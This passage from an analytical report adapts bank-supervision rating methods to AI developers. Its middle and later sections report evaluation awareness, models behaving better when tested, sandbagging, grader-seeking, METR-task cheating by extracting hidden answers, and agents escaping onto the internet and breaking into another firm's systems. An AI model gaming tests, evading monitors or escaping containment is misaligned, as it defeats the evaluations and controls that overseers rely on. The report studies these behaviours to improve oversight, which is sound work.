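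PAIRS also measured impact, mainly by a firm's liabilities, with adjustments for such things as how hard its products would be to replace. The typical index values were 0.25 for low impact, 2.25 for medium, 22.5 for high and 225 for extreme. APRA combined impact with probability to plan how much staff time each firm needed:

*Supervisory attention index = √(probability index × impact index)*

We can apply this to the two developers by scoring high business risk as 3, moderate business risk as 2, strong controls as 1 and weak controls as 3, and ignoring capital. A's net risk is then (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, which gives a probability index of 16. B's is (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5, which gives 39, so B looks more than twice as likely to fail.

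Now suppose that a failure at A would do ten times as much harm as one at B, because A's models are more capable and more people use them. If A has an impact index of 225 and B has one of 22.5, A's attention index is √(16 × 225) = 60 and B's is √(39 × 22.5), or about 30. The order has reversed, and A deserves about twice as much of the supervisor's time as B.

The amount of attention was one question and its character another. For the second, SOARS used a grid:

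| Impact | Low probability of failure | Lower medium | Upper medium | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme** | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure | Restructure |
| **High** | Normal | Oversight | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |
| **Medium** | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |
| **Low** | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |

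Under "oversight", APRA visited the firm more often and examined it more closely. Under "mandated improvement", it made specific demands and typically gave the firm 90 days to show how it would meet them. Under "restructure", it urged the firm to find a buyer and could remove senior officers or stop particular activities. A and B would both be in mandated improvement, A because its failure would do so much harm and B because it is more likely to fail.

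APRA designed SOARS so that supervisors could choose their tools but not the stance, because its staff had been too slow to act over HIH. A supervisor who disliked the stance therefore had a reason to go back and adjust the scores. APRA's managers regarded such adjustments as inevitable and tried to catch them through internal review.

APRA replaced both systems in 2020 with the one described in its *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model*. When it announced the change, APRA said that misconduct at financial firms and the growth of cyber risk had exposed gaps in the old categories. The new model has explicit categories for cyber risk and for governance, culture, pay and accountability. It sorts firms into tiers by size, complexity and how hard they would be to replace or wind up, and assigns each firm to one of five stages of supervisory intensity. APRA can also raise or lower an overlay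 for an entire industry to reflect outside conditions. A supervisor of AI developers could use a similar overlay when all their models improved at once.

### Canada's weakest-link rule

Under the framework OSFI adopted in 2024, supervisors rate the whole institution from 1 to 8 in each of the four categories. Under the weakest-link rule, the overall rating cannot be better than the worst category rating. There are no fixed weights, and OSFI can make the overall rating worse than any of the category ratings if a firm has problems in several categories.

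Ratings 1 to 4 correspond to Stage 0. They run from no significant issues to a "watchlist" for issues that OSFI expects to affect financial performance or critical operations unless the firm deals with them promptly. A 5 means the firm's viability could be at risk, but not within two years. A 6 means it could be at risk in one to two years, a 7 means there are serious doubts about its viability within one year, and an 8 means the firm is about to become unviable. OSFI says the extra detail helps it spot problems earlier than its previous four-level rating did. OSFI rates size separately, from Tier 1 to Tier 5, and the two ratings together determine how intensively it supervises the firm.

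These definitions assume that a failing firm gives plenty of warning. AI developers may give much less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again the day after the company resumed its hacking tests. A scale for developers would need to use something other than the number of years until trouble.

A good argument for the weakest-link rule is that OSFI intends each category rating to express a danger to the viability of the whole firm. If a firm has a 10% chance of failing because of its business model and a 2% chance of failing because of a technical breakdown, its total chance of failure must be at least 10%, so averaging the two to get 6% would be a mistake.

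However, OSFI's experience suggests that the category ratings do not always mean what the rule requires. OSFI reviewed the framework after a year, with comments from over a hundred participants, including financial institutions, industry associations and its own staff. Its *Summary report* says that the framework led to earlier intervention and better discussions of risk, but that the weakest-link rule may sometimes overstate the risk to a financial institution's viability, especially when non-financial risks determine the rating. A bank may have poor governance without being likely to fail. OSFI plans to keep the rule as its starting point but allow exceptions, and is phasing in the changes through the end of the 2026–27 fiscal year.

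The finding does not apply directly to AI. OSFI measures the risk that an institution will fail, so it has reason to give less weight to a weakness that would hurt a bank's reputation but not cause it to fail. A supervisor trying to prevent mass-casualty misuse would be concerned mostly with non-financial risks.

OSFI also intends to make clear that a firm with no supervisory findings can still be risky. Its 2024 ratings focus on issues it has identified and wants the firm to fix, but Developer A might have nothing obvious to fix and still be extremely dangerous if its controls failed.

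If a supervisor applied the weakest-link rule directly to business risk and control risk, A and B would both be rated high. Those ratings would overstate the probability of harm. A bank can fail because of either a bad business model or a technical breakdown, but a dangerous AI model and a failed safeguard usually have to occur together before anyone is hurt. The probability of both is no greater than the probability of either one. The only reason to apply the rule here would therefore be doubt about the ratings.

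### When the control rating is wrong

Suppose the supervisor has misjudged A. Its monitoring looks impressive, but the models can evade it, and its controls are really weak. The scores from the worked example then change as follows:

| Method | A, controls strong | B | A, controls really weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI's 1999 table | Moderate | High | High |
| Weakest-link rule | High | High | High |
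| PAIRS probability index | 16 | 39 | 81 |
| PAIRS attention index | 60 | 30 | 135 |

With weak controls, A's net risk under PAIRS is 3 instead of 2, and its probability index is five times what the supervisor thought. In OSFI's table, even a one-step error makes a large difference at the most dangerous firms. If A's controls were acceptable rather than strong, its net risk would be high. A firm with low inherent risk would stay at low after the same error.

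Even moderate doubt about A's controls raises its expected probability index considerably. Suppose the supervisor is 80% sure that the controls are strong and thinks there is a 20% chance that they are weak. The expected index is then 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 81 = 29, not 16. More than half of that total comes from the 20% chance that the controls are weak. Testing A's controls again would therefore be the most useful thing the supervisor could do about A, even though its rating looks acceptable.

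The mistake has no effect under the weakest-link rule, because A's rating was already high. But the rule would also give A no credit for improving its controls. If good and bad security lead to the same rating, the rating gives a developer no reason to pay for good security.

### Matching controls to the hazard

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, proposes that developers define pairs of measurements instead of a combined score (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests they block. When a model crosses the threshold for a risk indicator, the developer must meet the threshold for the matching control indicator or pause development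 until it can.

The thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can be a limit on the probability of a described event. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

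A developer that has set any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold can calculate the third. Suppose the tolerance for some disaster is a 1% chance a year, and a model with a certain hacking score would have a 20% chance a year of causing it without safeguards. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by at least 95%, because 20% × 0.05 = 1%. If a more capable model doubles the risk without safeguards to 40%, they must reduce it by at least 97.5%, because only 2.5% of the risk can now remain.

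This approach still sets controls against risk, as OSFI's partly did. Along the diagonal of OSFI's 1999 table, a more dangerous activity needed better controls to stay at moderate. But OSFI's scale stopped at "strong", and strong controls always brought the result down a step. Under SaferAI's proposal, the required level of control can exceed anything the developer is able to build. Campos and colleagues think this could realistically happen, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. A developer may then have to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit its models' capabilities instead.

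The paper also argues that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No AI developer has set an explicit tolerance of the kind the paper describes, so each sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough. The paper argues that this lets risk rise gradually as models improve.

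The numbers are hard to get. Nobody has observed how often a given hacking score leads to a disaster, so the paper suggests structured surveys of experts. They might estimate, for example, which task a model would have to perform to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. Such estimates could be badly wrong, and an error in the 20% figure would make the required level of control wrong too. The pairs also cover only dangers that somebody has thought to measure, although the paper recommends open-ended testing by insiders and outsiders to look for others.

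Controls are also hard to assess statistically, because it takes many trials to show that a safeguard rarely fails. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 independent trials without a failure, and for a limit of 2.5% it needs 119. To show directly that the failure rate is below one in a billion, it would need about three billion. Developers can automate many trials, but these count only if they resemble what a determined attacker, or a model trying to escape, would do.

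### Rules for rare, extreme harm

Banks fail often enough for supervisors to check their scales roughly against experience. APRA could compare its curve with decades of defaults, though even that was an imperfect guide. One of its officials told Black that HIH had a single-A credit rating until it collapsed. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. If a supervisor used the fourth-power curve for AI developers, the figures would look precise but have no basis in evidence about AI.

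The tolerances for frontier AI also have to be different. Another APRA official estimated that the agency commonly intervened in a large institution when its chance of being able to pay its customers over the next five years fell below 97%. A risk of up to 3% that an insurer cannot pay its claims may be tolerable because a government can compensate the policyholders, but very few people would accept the same risk of an engineered pandemic.

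Simple averaging seems the worst rule for harms of this kind, because good scores in unrelated areas can offset a serious danger. It also treats a one-point improvement in controls as equal to a one-point reduction in the hazard, whatever the starting level. OSFI's 1999 table is better because supervisors can see how they reached the result. But it lowers a very dangerous developer's risk rating if supervisors judge its controls to be strong, and that judgement is least reliable when the models are new.

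Weighting by impact correctly draws attention to developer A. It would distinguish less between the leading developers, since nearly all of them would be in the top band. APRA's square root also softens the effect, so a disaster a hundred times worse gets only ten times as much attention. This may be a sensible way to divide staff among thousands of banks and pension funds, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to run.

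Of these methods, paired thresholds suit that decision best. They apply to a specific activity and produce a clear answer, and a developer cannot offset a failure in one area with a success in another. Within paired thresholds, the weakest-link rule is useful for controls that all have to work. An alert is useless if nobody acts on it, so a supervisor should rate monitoring and response together by the worse of the two. The rule is too harsh for layers of protection that back each other up. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1%, provided their failures are independent. A supervisor should not assume independence where one AI model monitors another from the same family.

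OSFI's review found that caution has drawbacks. An APRA official defended erring on the safe side because looking more closely at a sound firm does little harm, while passing an unsound one is very hard on customers. This is a good reason to let even a doubtful rating trigger an inspection. Stopping a developer's work is far more disruptive than an inspection, so before doing that a supervisor should have to identify the threshold that the developer has failed to meet, or has failed to show that it meets.

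## How the technical risks of AI differ from financial risks

Financial supervisors designed their scores for firms whose main danger is losing money. The harms that people fear from AI developers are different and lack several features that a bank supervisor can take for granted. A supervisor can make up for some of these gaps by designing the score differently, but replacing capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, is much harder.

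### Losses without a unit or a history

A bank measures its potential losses in money, so it can add the estimated losses on its mortgages to those on its trading positions and compare the total with its capital. To calculate the expected loss on a loan, analysts multiply the probability that the borrower will default by the amount owed and by the share of it that the bank would not recover. If the chance of default is 2%, the borrower owes £100 million and the bank would lose 40% of that, the expected loss is £0.8 million. Decades of defaults provide evidence for each figure.

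Severe AI harms have no common unit of measurement. A supervisor might have to weigh a small chance of an engineered epidemic against a larger chance of a week without electricity, and no market sets their relative value. The definition of risk is also open to dispute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives with safety standards that define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general definition, a developer could count a delayed launch as a risk and an early one as an opportunity, so a public supervisor needs the safety definition.

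Supervisors also have very little history to learn from. Suppose five developers have each worked for four years without a catastrophe, and the risk was the same for all of them throughout. From those twenty developer-years, a supervisor could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above about 14% for each developer, because 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. The record would be even less informative about next year's models, which will probably be more capable than any before them.

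A single score for all these harms would therefore hide a value judgement and a lot of guesswork. It seems better to rate each kind of harm separately, describing its severity in words and giving its probability as a range. The legislature can then decide how much a power cut matters compared with an epidemic.

Bank risks can also be hard to measure. Before 2008, banks' models of mortgage securities relied heavily on data from years when American house prices did not fall nationwide, and the models failed when prices did. Operational losses, including those from cyber attacks, are hard to predict because a few rare events account for much of the total. In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to replace banks' own models for setting operational risk capital with a standard formula.

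Bank supervisors already work with poor numbers on cyber risk, the banking risk that most resembles AI risk. But banks' cyber losses are mostly financial, and banks have many small losses to learn from. Small AI incidents may eventually provide a similar record, but nobody yet knows how the number of small incidents relates to the chance of a very large one.

### Who bears the loss

When a bank fails, its shareholders can lose everything and its managers usually lose their jobs. The bank therefore has its own reasons to estimate credit risk well, and a supervisor who uses its estimate is relying on a figure the bank also uses to protect its own money. The harm from an AI developer's failures can fall mainly on other people. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company can keep growing after such an accident, so a supervisor should give less weight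 to a developer's own estimate of the harm it might do to outsiders and check more of the evidence behind it.

Markets provide little help in measuring the technical risks of AI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt international bank rules to AI, points out that no trading partners continuously reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's. Some developers have a share price, including Anthropic, which recently listed on the stock market according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a share price reflects danger to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

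This difference between banks and developers is one of degree. Bank shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and taxpayers and borrowers bore much of the cost of the 2008 financial crisis. Developers also have some reasons for caution, since accidents can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, even though this delayed its schedule.

A developer's finances still matter because they can put pressure on safety work, and the supervisor would read the accounts for signs of this. A large quarterly loss would be a good reason to examine the next launch more closely, though the loss itself would not be the harm, as it might be at a bank. Rapid growth could also justify a closer look if the company had promised investors more of it.

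### Models that react to the test

An AI model may behave differently in a test because it has detected signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". By contrast, examining a bank's loan book does not change whether borrowers repay, though bankers may make the figures look better than they are.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes what Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, found in work with OpenAI. During one long training run meant to make an experimental model more capable, the share of cases in which its written reasoning showed evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Alignment training, meant to make models behave better, at least doubled the rate. The experimental model also regularly searched nearby files for the program that would grade its work.

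Apollo and OpenAI then edited the models' reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about testing and decreased when they added such passages. This suggests that the tests made the models look safer than they were.

By contrast, a later study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, found that models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the study compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to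 23.5% of real ones.

The difference seems to depend on how a model interprets the test. The success rate was 61.3% in attempts where the reasoning correctly identified the test as one about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% where it treated the test as one about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study makes it hard to defend any standard correction to test scores, since a supervisor would not know whether to adjust them up or down.

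Awareness of being tested may often make little difference to how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. But what a model writes doesn't fully show what it can recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores don't show whether models use this ability, which they might do without mentioning it.

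Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers in its 2026 risk report whether a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, for example to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. A supervisor who took the low score at face value would set the business risk rating too low.

Evaluations of AI models are sometimes inconclusive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred so often to being tested. A supervisor would record this as a "don't know", which should receive a bad score.

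Better evidence has to come partly from real use. OpenAI also monitors training and internal work, and uses AI agents to search for conditions in which a model misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Monitors miss things, however, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one can see what the model would have done next. A supervisor could ask for each test result alongside the nearest figure from real use, and treat a large gap between them as a finding.

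Test scores may still be useful for comparing models, because in OpenAI's study the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But a supervisor needs to know how dangerous a model is, not only how it compares with others. OpenAI also warns that a new generation of models may easily recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous one. Developers therefore have to keep changing their tests, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

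### Three estimates for one model

Evaluation awareness is not the only reason a measurement can fail. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

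| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the lowest put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest amounted to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

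METR still reached a conclusion from other evidence. OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and METR did not think the model could fully automate AI research. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own figures, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

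A supervisor should record capability as a range and rate the tendency to cheat separately, which is safer than picking one row of the table. Counting cheating as failure may hide real ability, since breaking into a grading system takes skill, but counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it never did. If a decision would be different at 11 hours and at 270 hours, the supervisor needs more evidence before making it.

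Better behaviour in tests can also be a warning sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In a small experiment from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line telling two Anthropic models that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the older Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer could report much less cheating without having made its model much more honest.

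A fall in a bank's bad loans is usually good news unless someone has falsified the accounts. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, so a false entry in one place tends to leave a discrepancy somewhere else. Mehta points out that AI capability has no equivalent check. A developer's records don't have to balance in a way that would reveal an undiscovered ability. A supervisor should therefore ask the developer to explain any improvement in test results, and to show that it also appears in real use, before raising a rating because of it.

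### Sudden changes

Most of the loans a bank will hold next month are already on its books, so its credit risk usually changes gradually. A developer's risk can change a lot in one training run, as it did with the increase in evaluation awareness that Hobbhahn described. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A supervisor's rating from the day before the release would have covered a different set of risks. Reassessing the company on the day of release may also be too late, because a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it.

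Some apparent jumps may be noise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of a leading model released two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, though, so nobody could tell how much of the increase was real. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but the title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that measurement is still difficult.

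Banks can also deteriorate suddenly, as when depositors empty one in days or a trader builds up a ruinous position in an afternoon. But supervisors know these dangers well, while a new AI model may have abilities that nobody thought to test. Even steady progress is enough to make an annual rating out of date. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR's original chart showed, it grows eightfold in a year. A supervisor should therefore tie each rating to a particular model and a particular use, and review it at set points during training as well as before release.

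### What could replace capital

Capital absorbs a bank's losses. It also gives the bank's owners a reason to be careful, because they lose their money first, and it makes risky growth expensive, because a bank that takes more risk has to hold more capital. If capital is not enough, a central bank can lend to keep the financial system working. Mehta observes that there is no such backstop once a misaligned AI system has spread.

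Mehta's July 2026 proposal would instead give AI developers "safety buffers" made up of restrictions and extra checks rather than money. A riskier model would need more testing, more independent audits and stricter isolation from networks, and its developer would have to give it access to new tools and users more slowly. The proposal covers models that developers use for research and other internal work, which he considers among the least regulated uses of AI.

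#### Compute, autonomy and reach

Mehta would set the size of the buffer partly by a measure he calls effective compute-at-risk:

*Effective compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach*

Compute is the effective number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many users and other systems the model could affect if it were misaligned, compared with the most widely deployed model.

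A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and with an autonomy score of 0.8 might have a reach of 0.01 in isolation, which gives a score of 5 × 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 4 × 10^24. If containment fails and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises fifty-fold to 2 × 10^26, although the model is unchanged.

Mehta recognises the problem. He would recalculate the score whenever reach changed, and set a small minimum for the reach of any sufficiently capable model, so that isolation could never bring its score close to zero. Recalculation works when a developer decides to connect a model to something new. It does not work well for an escape, because the developer may not know that reach has changed until the damage is done. The minimum is therefore the more important remedy, and it depends heavily on the number. Mehta does not specify one, but he does give an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the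 strictest tier of controls, so we can test a few:

| Situation | Reach | Effective compute-at-risk | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, no minimum | 0.01 | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| Isolated, minimum of 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Isolated, minimum of 0.125 | 0.125 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| After containment fails | 0.5 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Even with a minimum of 0.05, the score would rise tenfold after an escape, and the model would have been in the wrong tier beforehand. A minimum of 0.125 would put it in the right tier, which is the strictest, but it would also put every isolated model with the same compute and autonomy there. Developers could not lower the scores of those models by isolating them further.

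Reach combines business risk and control risk. How far a model could spread if nothing stopped it is a business risk, while the chance that its isolation fails is a control risk. Setting a minimum reach involves an unstated guess about how often isolation will fail. In this example, a minimum of 0.05 equals the average reach if isolation has about an 8% chance of failing, and a minimum of 0.125 equals the average if that chance is about 23%. It would be clearer to use a reach of 0.5 for business risk and rate the isolation separately, based on evidence from attempts to break it.

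The relative scales are another weakness. Suppose this model and the most autonomous model in the industry both become twice as autonomous. The autonomy score stays at 0.8, so the formula shows no increase in risk. If only the industry leader becomes twice as autonomous, this model's score falls to 0.4 and its effective compute-at-risk halves, though it is as dangerous as before. A fixed scale would be much safer for deciding what controls a model needs, although Mehta considers a scale that moves with the industry an advantage.

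#### Testing and robustness

Mehta's second measure counts the hours that "red teams", people who attack a model to find its faults, have spent on it. He multiplies each team's hours by a weight for its independence and another for its access to the model:

*Weighted red-team hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)*

In his example, a developer's own staff spend 1,200 hours with full access, which an independence weight of 0.3 reduces to 360. An outside contractor's 400 hours count as 196, and a national AI safety institute's 80 hours count as 32 because it has limited access. Together, the 1,680 actual hours count as 588, well short of an illustrative minimum of 1,000.

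The weights would give developers a useful incentive. To make up the missing 412 hours, this developer would need about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, but only 412 from the institute if it gave the institute full access. However, hours measure effort, not what the testers learned, so Mehta would discount time spent on attacks that other teams had already tried. Adapting the measure to AI agents that test other models would be harder, since a developer could run thousands of them at once and accumulate a year's worth of hours overnight.

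The remaining measure is an alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, that measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta's example scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for this score, because a model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them could score close to 1. A misunderstanding like the one in OpenAI's study could also make a fairly safe model look unreliable. The score would be more useful if it were partly based on how the model behaves in real use.

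Mehta combines the measures so that a strength in one cannot offset a weakness in another. He also penalizes secrecy. His example model has a compute-at-risk of 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25, which is below the strictest tier. But its developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses those upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25 and put the model in the strictest tier. Using the upper figures when disclosure is incomplete is a good rule, and a supervisor could adopt it without the rest of the formula.

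#### Would the buffers work?

Developers would have an obvious reason to choose inputs that make their risk look lower. Banks did the same when regulators let them use their own models to calculate how much risk their assets carried, and so how much capital they needed. The latest Basel rules limit the benefit by requiring a bank to use a figure no lower than 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Mehta proposes similar standard tables for autonomy and reach, with developers publishing both their own figures and the standard ones. This would reduce gaming, but not if the standard tables were wrong.

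He also acknowledges a broader objection, that ratios and tiers could create false assurance when the measurements behind them are so uncertain. In response, he proposes testing and correcting the measures in pilot exercises. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not yet justify letting the formula decide whether a model is safe to run, because his thresholds are illustrative and he reports no experiments.

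Like capital, buffers would make risky growth more expensive, but unlike capital, even accurate buffers would not absorb any harm after an accident. Absorbing that harm depends mostly on people outside the company, such as those who repair vulnerable software or treat the victims of an outbreak. Mehta's proposal includes them in a separate early warning system, in which a government clearing house would pass reports of dangerous capabilities to groups of defenders with plans already in place. He would also require emergency shutdown plans, modelled on the "living wills" that explain how to wind up a large bank. A supervisor could count a well-tested shutdown plan as a control. Strong public defences, however, reduce the impact of an accident at any developer, so no single developer should get a better control rating because of them.

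### Insurance

Compulsory insurance might be a simpler substitute for some supervision. An insurer could inspect a developer, refuse to cover some unsafe practices and charge more for others, which would provide some of the price signal that Mehta finds missing. Insurance can also ensure that victims of smaller accidents receive compensation even if the developer runs out of money.

Insurance pays for harm without necessarily preventing it, which is why Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their account of mitigation. Insurers would also have as few past losses to learn from as supervisors do, and they limit how much they will pay. Suppose a developer has £10 billion of cover against a disaster that would cost £1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is £1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only £10 million, so the premium would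 reflect about 1% of the expected harm.

A supervisor could reasonably require insurance for harms that money can repair. It could also use an insurer's findings as evidence about a developer's controls. But the insurance itself should not improve the developer's rating for catastrophic risk, because it would not change the chance of a catastrophe.

### Risks across the sector

Ratings of individual developers can also miss dangers that build up across several of them. In finance this is called systemic risk, although EU law uses that term for large-scale risks from the most capable AI models, even where only one developer is involved. Banks are connected because they lend to one another and often own the same assets, while AI developers are connected more by shared weaknesses. Mehta lists common model designs, overlapping training data, the same cloud providers and software tools, and staff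 who move between companies. A method of getting past one developer's safeguards may work on similar models from other developers before they can respond.

Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of a serious safeguard failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same year is about three in a billion. But if half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, that chance is about 1%. The five individual ratings would be the same in both cases, so a supervisor has to look at what the developers have in common to tell the difference.

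Evaluation awareness may be one such shared weakness. Hobbhahn expects it to appear by default at any developer that uses modern reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels in a few months. If the same kind of test becomes unreliable at every developer at once, all their ratings could be wrong in the same direction.

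Developers also depend on a small group of outside evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its work from inside the company. Apollo and METR have also tested Anthropic's models. Working across companies gives evaluators valuable experience, but a blind spot in one evaluator's methods could affect the ratings of several developers. A supervisor should therefore sometimes commission a second evaluator that uses different methods, even when it has no complaint about the first.

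Mehta wants the supervisor, or another central body, to watch for the same kind of attack succeeding at two or more developers, or for several developers crossing a dangerous-capability threshold at around the same time. It would also track how fast the leading developers' total compute-at-risk was growing, along with two faster-moving signs: progress on benchmarks for AI agents, and models crossing preset dangerous-capability thresholds. When progress accelerated, every leading developer would need larger buffers. Mehta admits that the measurements for this do not exist yet, and that banks took decades to build the equivalent reporting.

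The proposal is less convincing about what should happen when progress slows. Bank regulators can relax capital requirements in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Mehta would also relax AI controls when progress slows, partly because he thinks rules that can loosen are more likely to survive changes of government. He may be right about the politics, and a slowdown might justify fewer emergency reviews. But a model that needed strict isolation during rapid progress is just as capable afterwards, so its developer should have to keep it isolated until there is evidence that this is no longer necessary for safety.

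## Governance: rating the board and senior management

Tests, monitoring and containment help only if a company's board and senior managers act on what they learn. Financial supervisors therefore treat these leaders as a control and rate them. APRA gives the board one score instead of a separate score for each type of risk. This seems right, because a board that ignores bad news weakens every other control.

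It is also easy for a supervisor to describe governance at length without learning anything. American bank supervisors use a rating system called CAMELS, whose M stands for management. OSFI once used it too, and a senior official there told Black that supervisors could write a nice essay about an institution under CAMELS without necessarily knowing much about it. To avoid this at an AI developer, a supervisor would need questions it can answer from records and interviews.

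### Questions for a developer

| What a bank supervisor examines | Question about a developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Board's knowledge | Do directors know what the newest models can do and how they have misbehaved? | Board papers, minutes, interviews with directors |
| Board's independence | Has the board ever refused or delayed something the chief executive wanted? | Minutes, directors' shareholdings and business ties |
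| Named responsibility | Which executive answers for each danger, such as an escape during testing? | Statements of responsibility, signatures on release decisions |
| Standing of the risk function | Do safety staff ever win an argument with a product team? | Objections and how they ended, budgets, access to computing power |
| Incentives | What does a senior person lose by delaying a launch? | Pay terms, share agreements, bonus targets |
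| Culture | Can staff report bad news without damaging their careers? | Interviews with current and former staff, complaints, exit agreements |
| Limit on acceptable risk | What would make the company stop? | The safety framework, its earlier versions, decisions made close to a threshold |

A supervisor could check the board's knowledge by picking an incident and tracing how it was reported up to the directors. The supervisor would compare what the engineers wrote at the time with what the directors eventually read, and note the dates of each. At OpenAI in early July 2026, even the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, so the directors are unlikely to have known.

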